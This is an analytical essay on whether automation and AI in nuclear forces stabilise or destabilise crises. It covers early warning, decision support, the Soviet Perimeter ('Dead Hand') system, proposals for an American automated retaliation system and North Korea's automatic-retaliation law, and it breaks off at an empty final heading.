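# Does autonomy in nuclear forces stabilise or destabilise crises?

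## What makes a nuclear crisis stable, and which parts of a nuclear force can be automated?

Autonomy in nuclear forces means using machines to do some of the work of warning of a nuclear attack, advising leaders, or carrying or firing nuclear weapons, without a person directing each step. Nine states have nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Nuclear forces began using automation in the 1960s, long before the present interest in artificial intelligence (AI).

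Strategists disagree about how more automation would affect a crisis, when two nuclear-armed governments are close to war and each is guessing at the other's next move. Some expect it to stabilise the crisis, because it could make retaliation certain and give leaders more time. Others expect it to cause false alarms and misread signals, and to increase the incentive to fire first.

### Crisis stability and strategic stability

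A crisis is stable when neither side feels pressed to strike first, a condition called crisis stability. Two governments can hate each other, and even exchange conventional fire, while the crisis between them stays stable in this sense. Stability depends on whether either government thinks it could lose its weapons or leaders by waiting. A government that wants no war may still resort to preemption, which means striking first in the belief that an attack is imminent and that going second would be worse.

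Suppose a leader assigns the value W to a crisis that passes without an attack, A to absorbing an enemy first strike, and F to striking first, and thinks the enemy will attack with probability p. Waiting is then worth (1 − p)W + pA, so striking first looks better once p exceeds (W − F)/(W − A). With W at 0 and A at −100, F might be −90 if striking first would still bring heavy retaliation, and the leader would have to be more than 90 per cent sure of an attack before preemption looked attractive. If striking first would destroy most of the enemy's weapons, F might be −30, and the threshold would fall to 30 per cent. The numbers are invented, and real leaders under stress probably don't reason this neatly. But the formula separates how much a government gains by going first from how likely it thinks an attack is, and automation might change either.

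Strategic stability is a broader idea than crisis stability, and its definition varies. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), divide it into crisis stability and arms race stability, the absence of any incentive to build up a nuclear force. Improving one can weaken the other. If a state hides many more missiles, it may feel safer in a crisis, but its rival may respond by building more of its own. The political scientist Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, uses the term for a situation in which two or more countries see the balance of power between them as stable, so that none is driven to start or escalate a war it does not intend. Deliberate war remains possible under this definition. A claim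 that AI "undermines strategic stability" may therefore concern weapons building over decades or decisions made within an hour, and evidence about one may have little bearing on the other.

Pressure to strike first is only one way a crisis can go wrong. In their June 2025 SIPRI paper, *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer distinguish deliberate escalation from inadvertent and accidental escalation. Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts intentionally but escalates the crisis without expecting to, usually by crossing a line that matters to the other side. Accidental escalation results from a mistake or an unauthorised act. Both can happen even in a crisis that is stable in the strict sense.

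### From launch to decision

Most of the remaining vocabulary describes moments in a missile attack. Suppose that one nuclear-armed state fires missiles at another.

1. Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines, and radars later pick up the missiles in flight. Software turns the readings into tracks.
2. Operators judge whether the tracks are real, how many missiles there are and where they are heading. They also look for innocent explanations, such as a faulty sensor.
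3. Commanders pass the warning to the leader, with an assessment and a set of options.
4. The leader decides whether to fire back before the missiles land or to wait.
5. The missiles land. If the leader waited, any reply now depends on which weapons, which people and which communication links have survived.

Launch on warning means firing at the fourth step. It saves weapons that the attack might have destroyed on the ground, but it means acting on sensor reports alone. A leader can reasonably wait only with some confidence in a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. That capability depends largely on weapons that are hard to find, above all submerged submarines and mobile missile launchers on land. An attacker can try to destroy it with a counterforce strike, which targets nuclear weapons rather than cities.

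An attacker can also try to prevent retaliation by decapitation, which means killing the leadership or cutting its links to its forces before it can order the use of surviving weapons. A submarine that survives an attack is of little use if the government cannot communicate with it. Governments that fear decapitation have a reason to consider pre-delegation, which gives lower commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. They have the same reason to consider automated launch, in which a machine, once switched on, can fire without a further human decision.

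The time leaders have to decide on nuclear use depends on the situation and on geography. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, writes that launch on warning may leave "mere minutes", while other situations may allow days or weeks. He describes the decision as the end of a long process that many connected systems feed, and objects to the popular picture of one dramatic choice by a head of state. Chernavskikh and Palayer point out that missiles travel shorter distances between neighbours such as India and Pakistan, which leaves less time to decide and adds to the pressure to retaliate on warning.

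Nuclear command and control is the people, sensors, links and procedures through which a state warns of nuclear use, decides on it and orders it. American doctrine distinguishes the exercise of authority from the equipment and organisation that make it possible, and Shanahan thinks this distinction matters for AI. Exercising authority means managing forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces to act. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems that support this work, and many ordinary military networks feed information into them or could do so. "Putting AI into nuclear command and control" can therefore mean almost anything from a better filter on a radar screen to a machine that gives orders.

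### Fixed rules and machine learning

Automated systems in a nuclear force can be rule-based or use machine learning. A rule-based system follows if-then instructions that programmers wrote beforehand, such as raising an alert if a heat source stays above a certain brightness for a certain time. Developers train a machine-learning system on a large set of examples, such as sensor recordings of rockets, aircraft and sunlit clouds, and an algorithm adjusts the system until it sorts them well. Such a system often gives a level of confidence with its answer. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are machine-learning systems trained on huge amounts of text.

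Calling a system "AI" does not identify which kind it is. Horowitz observes that people tend to reserve the term for what computers cannot yet do, and to call a capability programming once it works.

Rule-based systems fail in cases their writers did not foresee. The Soviet Oko satellite system, which falsely reported an American missile attack in 1983, used no machine learning. A machine-learning system is most likely to fail on cases unlike its training data, and its developers may be unable to trace how it reached an answer, which engineers call the black-box problem. There is no large collection of real nuclear attacks to learn from, so Horowitz expects developers to train warning algorithms on simulated data, which adds the risk that the simulation is wrong. Su and colleagues report a similar worry that there have been too few nuclear crises for a machine to learn much from them about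 how leaders behave.

### Five places where autonomy can enter

Early warning is the most familiar part of a nuclear force that can be automated. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes American warning systems as semi-automated, with machines detecting and tracking possible launches and human operators interpreting the results. Machine learning is starting to be used in limited ways. In 2024 the arms maker Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile, in order to reduce false tracks.

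In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys technology from commercial companies, invited bids for more ambitious software that would combine video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports into one picture of missile threats. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026) requires the software to display data within five seconds of receiving it, and preferably within two. It also asks for alerts that can support a human analyst or feed "automated workflows". It is unclear how much this tells us about nuclear warning, because the project description covers space and missile threats in general. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) treats the project mainly as a matter of missile defence, where operators with too few interceptors must decide quickly what to shoot at. The Pentagon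 was also still seeking bids, so the description is evidence of what it wants rather than of a working system. Outsiders know even less about warning software in Russia and China.

Decision support, the next link in the chain, is software that sorts information, forecasts or recommends while a person decides. Older planning tools can run on fixed rules, but the current interest is in machine learning, including language models. American officials have said openly that they want to use AI but have given few details. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, said in October 2024 that advanced AI gives "decision advantage" and asked for a human decision in the loop, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025). In March 2025 he told a Senate subcommittee that his command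 would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", with humans keeping authority over it. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told a conference in August 2026 that the Pentagon was modernising nuclear command and control and integrating AI and autonomous systems, according to Salem, in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*. The reported remarks don't make clear whether the AI goes into nuclear command itself or into the forces around it.

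Independent observers differ somewhat on how far AI has entered nuclear systems. In September 2025 Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures, though he thought it "all but certain" that AI would enter indirectly through neighbouring systems. Lora Saalman of SIPRI wrote in February 2026 that the United States and China both showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and nuclear-related systems, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. The defence analysts Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, think that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, with some progress on using AI to protect nuclear command networks from cyberattack.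 These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because "nuclear-related" systems include many that are not part of formal nuclear command. The most defensible reading is that machine learning is entering the systems around nuclear decisions, but nobody outside government can show that it advises a leader on nuclear use.

Shanahan (2026) has since put more weight on this indirect route. In a September speech, *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, he argues that the most consequential danger may lie more in AI shaping what commanders believe and how fast they act than in any direct authority over the weapons.

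Automating the launch decision would take little machine intelligence. A few fixed rules would be enough to send an order when sensors register nuclear explosions and the capital has stopped communicating. The known precedents are similarly simple, and they kept people involved. By most accounts, the Soviet Perimeter system passed launch authority to lower-ranking officers if the leadership stopped answering. The American system for sending launch orders automated their delivery, but only after a person had activated it. As of 2026, the public record consists mostly of promises. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review commits the country to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. By SIPRI's count in June 2025, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had made some explicit pledge of human control. Outsiders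 cannot check what any of the nine has built.

Uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons raise a separate issue, because a vehicle can steer itself for months without having any power to fire. The main example is Russia's Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle with a massive nuclear charge that President Vladimir Putin described in 2018. It could in theory wait for years near an enemy coast. Horowitz notes a dispute over whether it exists and how close it is to deployment. Chernavskikh and Palayer write that it will "reportedly" operate autonomously. In August 2026, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) still described Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drones as under development. Public descriptions mainly cover the vehicle's range and warhead, and give little idea of whether rules or machine learning would guide it or what it would do if it lost contact with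 its commanders. The United States has instead chosen to have a crew on its new B-21 bomber. In 2016 General Robin Rand, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, said that the Air Force planned a crewed aircraft and that he liked "the man in the loop", particularly for the nuclear mission.

The last place for automation is outside the nuclear force, in conventional forces that can find nuclear weapons, threaten them or blind the systems that control them. Machine learning is furthest along here. Image-recognition software can search drone and satellite pictures for mobile missile launchers. Under water, the US Navy's Task Force Ocean research effort aimed to build data sets about the ocean and train algorithms to track better than humans. Whether such tools can find enough launchers or submarines to matter is contested, but armed forces now use AI in war. Scharre and Depp report that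 the Pentagon used it for intelligence analysis and planning in its operations against Iran in 2026, and Agahi adds that it helped to identify potential targets and greatly reduced the time that targeting took. These operations show that the tools work, but because Iran has no nuclear weapons, they don't show how well the tools would perform against a nuclear force that was trying to hide.

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a magazine article of June 2026, makes the bolder claim that AI is increasingly part of American "left of launch" work, meaning efforts to predict a missile launch and disable the missile before it leaves the ground. The article draws on government documents, contracting records and commanders' statements, which are reasonable evidence of intentions but weaker evidence of working capability. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Scharre and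 Depp's account of a department focused elsewhere.

AI in conventional forces also matters to nuclear crises because nuclear and conventional forces often share missiles, satellites or command links, a problem specialists call entanglement. American early-warning satellites watch for both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. SIPRI's paper gives the example of an AI-assisted cyberattack on a space system that serves both nuclear and conventional forces. The attacker may mean it as part of a conventional war, while the victim responds as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

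### Three disputes, and why the evidence is thin

Three disagreements about automation recur in the literature. The first, on signalling, is whether automation shows an opponent more clearly what a government will do or makes its moves easier to misread. The second, on de-escalation, is whether machines give leaders more room to step back, by saving time and keeping soldiers out of harm's way, or less room, by speeding everything up. The third, on preemption, is whether automation removes the point of a first strike by making retaliation certain, or adds to the pressure to strike first by making weapons easier to find and warnings harder to trust.

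Direct evidence is scarce. The only wartime use of nuclear weapons was in 1945, against a country that had none, so nobody can compare crises between nuclear powers that ended in nuclear war with crises that did not, let alone sort them by how much automation each side had. Horowitz thinks it is hard to make a strong empirical claim, "or even a weak one", about how advances in algorithms will affect nuclear stability. The integration of AI is too recent, and he finds that one can build a logical argument on either side.

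Researchers therefore work with substitutes. They study past false alarms, survey politicians and the public about imagined threats, run wargames with officials or students, and, more recently, have language models play governments. Researchers can observe something real with each method, but not a leader who believes that missiles are on the way. Shanahan similarly argues that no current model or simulation can capture the whole American command system in a real crisis, and that exercises and wargames are therefore crucial but insufficient.

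Secrecy is the other obstacle. Su and colleagues say the structure of nuclear command systems is opaque and varies greatly between states. Even the term means different things, since Chinese usage refers mainly to software and American usage includes a whole set of infrastructure. Governments have good reason to hide the details, because an enemy who understood a warning system could try to fool it. But this secrecy also leaves rivals unsure how a state's system works. Shanahan warns that it could be destabilising if others merely believe a state is bringing AI into nuclear command or thinking of reducing human oversight, and such a belief can be wrong.

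## Would automatic retaliation remove the reason to strike first?

The best argument for automated launch is that it weakens the reason for a decapitation strike. Killing an enemy's leaders gains a government little if the enemy's missiles will launch without them.

### How certain retaliation could calm both sides

The earlier example, in which avoiding war was worth 0 and absorbing a first strike was worth −100, illustrates how large the effect might be. Striking first was worth −30 to a government that expected little retaliation and −90 to one that expected a lot. If q is the chance that retaliation follows a decapitation strike, striking first is worth −30(1 − q) − 90q = −(30 + 60q). It is then the better choice only if the attacker is more than 30 + 60q per cent sure that the enemy is about to attack. This threshold rises from 30 per cent when there is no chance of retaliation to 87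 per cent when the chance is 95 per cent.

The government that owns the system might also become less quick to launch on a warning. Suppose its sensors report an attack, and the leader thinks the report is true with probability r. Launching at a false alarm would cause a loss L, and failing to retaliate after a real attack would cause a loss N. If the leader waits, retaliation still follows a real attack with probability q, so launching at once looks better only when r is greater than L/(L + N(1 − q)). If L and N are equal, a leader with no confidence in later retaliation launches once the alarm seems more likely true than false, while a leader who is 90 per cent confident of later retaliation waits until the alarm seems about 91 per cent likely to be true.

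This reasoning depends on several assumptions. A machine that sends launch orders can't replace destroyed missiles, so q can't exceed the chance that enough missiles survive. The attacker has to know about the system and believe it works. The owner has to trust it enough to wait while enemy missiles may be in the air. The owner's main reason to launch must also be punishment, because a leader who hopes to destroy enemy missiles before they take off gains nothing from a promise of later retaliation.

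Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, call the argument a "potential" case for automation because very few scholars advocate automating nuclear use. They write that nearly all scholars, including the relative optimists, see substantial risk in removing people from the decision.

### What the Soviet Union built

The closest real case is Perimeter, a Soviet system nicknamed Dead Hand. A government decree assigned its development to the Yuzhnoye design bureau in August 1974, according to Missilery.info, a website on missile history. The new element was a command missile, which carried a powerful radio transmitter and could transmit launch orders to every missile on duty in the country.

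Somebody had to switch the system on first, and would do so only in a crisis. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes the switch as a coded message from the General Staff, the top military command, to a radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the codes that kept lower-ranking officers from launching missiles on their own authority. Blair, a former American missile launch officer, had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details.

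Once switched on, the system monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, according to Thompson (2009), a journalist who investigated it for Wired magazine. If the sensors registered an explosion, the system checked its communication links to the General Staff. If a link still worked, the system would shut itself off, since people were still alive to decide. If the links had failed, Thompson writes, launch authority passed to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.

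The command missiles then carried the order. By Blair's account, they stood in silos or on mobile launchers up to 600 miles from the radio station. During a flight of about 30 minutes, they would pass over the missile fields and broadcast firing signals directly to the nuclear missiles below. Those missiles, including the ones on trucks, would launch without any action by local crews.

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles that took off 40 minutes apart, but did not recognise the test they were part of. Blair identifies the first, launched from the Kapustin Yar test site, as a command missile that relayed a launch order to an SS-18 missile in a silo in Kazakhstan. The SS-18 then flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

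Former Soviet officials disagree about how much of this system was automatic, and about whether the automatic part ever existed. Two of them spoke to the researcher John Hines for a Pentagon-funded study, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). In December 1992 General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said that the system was in place and that a combination of light, radioactivity and air pressure would launch the command missiles without anyone pushing a button. Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger but that the Soviet Union had never put it into service. He said Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, had rejected the design on Korobushin's advice.

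Both records come from notes, and neither man offered documents. The 1984 test doesn't settle the matter either. In Blair's account, the General Staff activated the radio station, which then sent the order, so the test showed that the command missiles worked but not that sensors could set them off. Other accounts put people at the last step. Field (2019), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, mentions three officers in a bunker. In *The Dead Hand*, quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, the journalist David Hoffman writes that duty officers would launch the command missiles if they had advance permission, seismic evidence of nuclear strikes and no communications. Blair mentions only a small team that carried out "certain mechanical procedures", which leaves open whether its members could refuse.

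There is therefore better evidence for the command missiles and the arrangement for passing on authority than for the automatic trigger. If officers in the bunker had a choice, Perimeter was a form of pre-delegation with automated delivery of the order, and we can learn less from it about automated launch than its nickname suggests. Its current state is also uncertain. Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, has described it as improved and functioning, but Warrior Maven points out that it is unclear what he meant by either word.

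### Did Perimeter let Soviet leaders wait?

Two of Thompson's Soviet sources claimed the system was meant to restrain their own side. Valery Yarynich, a former officer who had worked on it, said it existed "to avoid a tragic mistake".

Thompson explains that if radar picked up something ominous but unclear, leaders could switch Perimeter on and wait, because it is much easier to confirm explosions at home than launches far away. Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that it was meant to "cool down all these hotheads". In an interview with the American broadcaster NPR, republished by KPBS (2009), Thompson concluded that the system had probably made everyone safer.

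Both men were speaking decades after the work began, and people who build such a machine have reason to remember it as a safety device. Korobushin's 1992 interview is evidence against their account. Korobushin, who was responsible for the missile forces' control systems, told Hines and colleagues that the main objective was to be able to launch as soon as an American attack was detected. Satellites would give about 30 minutes' notice, and radar would confirm the attack about 14 minutes before impact. An order took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to every launch site, so leaders could deliberate for more than 10 minutes and still fire in time. The Soviet Union had spent billions of roubles on launch on warning, which Perimeter would supposedly make unnecessary.

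Surikov told Hines and colleagues more bluntly that knowledgeable Soviet leaders didn't believe their communications, launch systems and missiles were reliable enough to ride out an attack and respond effectively. They therefore preferred preemption, and regarded launch on warning as a much less attractive fallback because it let the United States fire its arsenal. Korobushin disagreed about intentions, insisting that nobody on the Soviet side would have struck first, but neither man describes a leadership that planned to wait. If Surikov is right, Soviet leaders thought q was low and also wanted to limit the damage to their own country, which retaliating after an attack can't do.

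The argument that assured retaliation lets leaders wait before launching is still logically sound. But none of these accounts describes a leader who switched Perimeter on during an alarm and then held back because of it.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

Two American deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the United States might need a system of its own. Their starting premise is that leaders have less and less time to decide. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive. Land-based missiles take about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at least five times the speed of sound, might hit six minutes after launch.

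Lowther and McGiffin consider three other solutions to the time problem. The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, for example by putting land-based missiles on roads and railways. It could adopt a policy of preemption, attacking first when intelligence showed that an enemy was preparing to strike. Or it could place weapons near its adversaries' borders, so that they faced the same time pressure and had a reason to negotiate. They find drawbacks in all three and offer AI as a fourth option. The president would choose responses in advance, and the system would detect an attack, select among those responses and direct the forces. Lowther and McGiffin are less committed to this than their title suggests, since they write that AI may ease the time problem "to a small degree" and that their main concern is the problem and not any particular solution.

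Five years later, a follow-up article in War on the Rocks, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, proposed a more specific design. A newly elected president would go through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warnings faster and show the president the chosen response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would also authorise that response. Several algorithms of different design would have to agree on each assessment, and a human would step in if they disagreed. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary, in the hope of deterring an attack.

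The design addresses a real weakness. Lowther and McGiffin point out that a president who has never practised the decision would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information and make it. But rehearsal and better displays would help in manual mode, without anyone turning on the automatic mode.

Only half of the stabilising argument also holds for automatic mode. An attacker would still face near-certain retaliation, but the president, having decided in advance to launch on warning, would gain no time to see whether an alarm was real. Perimeter was supposed to wait for nuclear explosions and a loss of contact, whereas the American system would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons and, as Field notes, wouldn't necessarily wait for a detonation.

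Horowitz told Field that the person who might catch a false alarm could defer to the machine, or might not be there. He also doubted that the United States would want such a system, because a country with secure second-strike forces can lose some warning time and still retaliate. Lowther and McGiffin answer that relying on a second strike means accepting a first one, with many American deaths and perhaps the loss of the country's leaders. That is true, but their system wouldn't stop the incoming missiles either. It would save American missiles that might otherwise be destroyed on the ground.

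Former officials who worked on nuclear policy under President Joe Biden show little interest in automatic retaliation. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire recalls suggesting in 2021 that the government rule out using AI for nuclear decisions. Pentagon staff found this odd because they couldn't see why anyone would use AI that way. McGuire favours AI in early warning but wants a human to make any initial decision to use nuclear weapons.

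### North Korea's public threat

Unlike the Soviet Union, which kept its system secret, North Korea has made its policy of automatic retaliation public. A law its parliament adopted in September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the country's nuclear weapons. The third article requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if an enemy attack endangers the command system.

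The wording of the North Korean law resembles a description of Perimeter, but it mentions no sensors or computers. "Automatically" could mean that a machine would fire or that officers have standing orders to fire, which would be pre-delegation. The condition is also looser than the Soviet one. Perimeter needed evidence of a nuclear explosion and dead communication links, while the North Korean law requires only that an attack endanger the command system, and doesn't specify a nuclear attack. A conventional missile strike on a command bunker might be enough.

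North Korea's law threatens retaliation after decapitation, which meets the requirement that the attacker should know about the threat. The law does much less to encourage North Korea to wait, because another article permits it to use nuclear weapons first if it judges that an attack on its leadership or nuclear command is near, even a non-nuclear attack.

### Can a secret system deter anyone?

The Soviet Union told almost nobody about Perimeter. George Shultz, the American secretary of state under Ronald Reagan, told Thompson that he had never heard of it, and neither had the Soviet arms negotiator Yuli Kvitsinsky. An American government considering a decapitation strike couldn't have taken Perimeter into account.

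In the NPR interview, Thompson gave three explanations for why the Soviets kept the system secret. Officials were secretive by habit, they feared that the United States would disable or trick a system it knew about, and they had built it to calm their own leaders. The last explanation only partly answers the objection, because a secret system can make its owner's leaders more willing to wait but can't deter an attacker who doesn't know about it.

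Korobushin did claim a kind of deterrent effect. Asked about a 1980 American directive that suggested targeting the Soviet leadership early in a war, he said that doing so would have been "futile" because of the Dead Hand. If so, the Soviets had a good reason to tell the Americans about it. Lowther and McGiffin assert that the United States did learn of Perimeter, and then signalled through its nuclear doctrine that it wouldn't target Soviet leaders directly. If true, this would be the best evidence that such a system can discourage decapitation, but they give no date or document, and the claim is hard to reconcile with Shultz's ignorance of the system.

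Publicising an automatic retaliation system can help it deter an attack, but an adversary who knows which sensors and links matter can try to fool or destroy them. The adversary also has no obvious way to check that an announced system exists or is switched on. The announcement could help an aggressor as well as a government that only wants to avoid attack.

### Could it fire by mistake?

When an interviewer asked Korobushin whether an earthquake might set off the Dead Hand, he replied that the system was off and would be activated only in a crisis. Keeping it off protects against accidents in ordinary times, but in a crisis forces are on alert and people are most likely to misread an accident. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly increased in a crisis.

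Requiring several conditions for a launch reduces the risk of a mistake, as defenders can point out, but it helps less if one event can meet more than one of them. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose a false explosion reading and a failure of all the links each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring during a crisis. If they were unrelated, they would coincide once in a million crises. But an accidental or terrorist nuclear explosion in Russia, a possibility raised in a Slate essay, could both cause an explosion reading and cut the links. If such an explosion had a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening during a crisis and cut the links half the time, the risk of a wrongful launch would be 1 in 20,000, or fifty times higher.

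Lowther and McGiffin reply that redundancy has worked so far. The United States has had about three dozen accidents with nuclear weapons since 1950, and none produced a nuclear explosion. The country also checks infrared satellite warnings against radar. But the safety record of warheads is little evidence of how reliably a system would interpret an attack. Requiring different algorithms to agree also gives limited protection, because they can make the same error if they learned from the same simulated attacks. Officers in a bunker might catch a mistake, but with the communication links dead they would have little information beyond the readings that triggered the system.

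### Could anyone stop it?

A system that works as designed might still turn a small nuclear war into a total one. Korobushin said that American exercises in the mid-1980s had included three to five selective strikes on Soviet territory. Soviet forces had never planned selective strikes, and would have answered even limited American use with full force. The Dead Hand, as he described it, would launch all remaining missiles. If a limited strike had cut the links to Moscow, nothing in that design would have kept the response limited.

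A fair reply is that an attacker who destroys the enemy's leadership has already killed the people who could agree to a ceasefire, whether or not retaliation is automatic. Perimeter could be stopped before launch by restoring its link to the General Staff. Lowther and McGiffin's version would also match the scale of the response to the attack.

Matching the first response doesn't end a war, however. Somebody still has to decide what to do next and talk to the enemy, and Lowther and McGiffin themselves list ending a nuclear war among the tasks that need continuous communication. Human successors might fail at this, but they could try. By Blair's account of Perimeter, even the crews beside the missiles couldn't have held fire.

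### Submarines and successors

The United States had most of the parts for its own version of Perimeter. It deployed command missiles, called the Emergency Rocket Communications System, and built seismic and radiation sensors to detect nuclear explosions around the world. According to Thompson, it never combined them into an automatic retaliation system because it feared accidents.

The United States relied on people rather than an automatic system. During the Cold War it kept a command post in the air so that someone could respond if Washington was destroyed, and it made sure that Moscow knew. Blair reports that American commanders also had advance authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Those arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, and the conditions closely resemble Perimeter's, except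 that meeting them gave a commander a choice.

Submarines also help assure retaliation, but their crews still need an order, so retaliation depends on successors who can give one and surviving communication links to send it. Pre-delegating launch authority has dangers too, because a commander might fire without good reason or refuse to fire. But an attacker who counts on refusal must assume that every successor will refuse.

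Under the earlier formula, if human successors have a 90 per cent chance of retaliating, the attacker's threshold is 84 per cent. A machine that raised that chance to 99 per cent would lift the threshold to about 89 per cent. This small gain has to be weighed against the added risk of starting a nuclear war by accident. But a machine that raised a state's chance of retaliating from 20 to 90 per cent would double the threshold, from 42 to 84 per cent.

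Automatic retaliation is therefore most useful to a government with survivable missiles but fragile leadership and communications. ChinaTalk similarly claims, in the introduction to its discussion, that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States doesn't. Horowitz likewise expects states with less confidence in their second-strike forces to take more dangerous risks with AI. A government with fragile leadership and communications could instead spend on more successors, more command posts and better links, which would raise q without relying on a machine to judge whether a war had begun.

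## Does automation make nuclear threats more believable?

The most believable nuclear threat is to retaliate for a nuclear attack, because a government that has already lost its cities has little reason to hold back. Governments also make nuclear threats over smaller stakes, such as an ally's territory or a conventional war that is going badly. These are harder to believe because both sides know that carrying one out against another nuclear power would probably bring ruinous retaliation.

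In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) traces the problem of making nuclear threats believable to the security commitments that the United States took on around the world after 1945. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, illustrate how hard it is to protect an ally with nuclear threats by quoting the French president Charles de Gaulle, who questioned whether Americans would really "trade New York for Paris". Even a country without nuclear weapons may doubt such a threat, because carrying it out would do serious political and economic harm to the country that made it. Schwartz and Horowitz also cite statistical work and case studies by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for more than self-defence.

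The argument for automation starts from the fact that a leader who has to carry out a nuclear threat can consider the consequences and decide not to fire. A computer will fire regardless of the consequences, unless its program takes them into account. Other ways of making a nuclear threat look dangerous, such as pre-delegation or keeping missiles on high alert, still leave the decision to fire to a person.

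### Leaving something to chance

The American economist Schelling (1980) proposed a way round the credibility problem in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. A leader who can't convince an opponent that he would start a nuclear war on purpose can instead create a situation in which a false alarm, a panicking officer or a misreading of the other side's intentions might start a war that neither side wants. This tactic, called brinkmanship, coerces an opponent by raising a shared risk of war that neither side fully controls.

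In one of Schelling's examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who presses the accelerator to the floor and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker needn't believe that the driver wants to die, because at that speed they could crash without anyone choosing to. But the driver runs the same risk, and the car may crash before the hitchhiker understands the demand. Schelling calls this the risk of inadvertent fulfilment.

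A different tactic is to give up the ability to back down. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve or crash. Automated launch is closer to this tactic because it is meant to make nuclear use certain if the opponent crosses a stated line, although the chance of a malfunction adds the kind of risk Schelling described.

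Schelling's arithmetic suggests that a threat can work without making punishment certain. Suppose that a target gains 1 if it defies a threat and escapes punishment, but loses 9 if it is punished. Any risk of punishment above 10 per cent should then make it comply. Suppose also that the government making the threat gains 1 if the target complies and loses 20 if it has to punish, and that there is a 10 per cent chance that the target will defy the threat regardless, perhaps because it misunderstood or had already committed itself. Threatening certain punishment is then worth 0.9 − (0.1 × 20), or −1.1, which is worse than making no threat. Threatening a risk of just over 10 per cent is worth about 0.7. The numbers are invented, but they show how a government could do worse by relying on a machine that always fires when a threat is defied than by threatening a smaller risk of punishment.

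### Tying hands and sinking costs

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two kinds of costly signal that leaders can use to back a threat. They tie their hands when they make backing out damaging or impossible, for example by issuing the threat in public so that people at home will punish them for retreating. They sink costs when they incur costs up front, for example by mobilising troops. Those costs are gone whether or not the leaders fight, so mobilising shows that they care about the issue without making retreat any more painful.

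Automated launch is mainly a way of tying hands. Reiter, quoted by Schwartz and Horowitz, writes that handing a commitment to a computer is perhaps "the most extreme form of tying hands". Leaders who break a public promise might lose office, but they can't break it at all if they have truly given up control.

In Fearon's mathematical model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands creates a greater risk of war. If the same is true of nuclear threats, a government could gain from automating them while making war more likely. However, the model concerns penalties that leaders face at home, such as losing an election, which are far less severe than being unable to stop a nuclear launch.

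### When would a threatened government give way?

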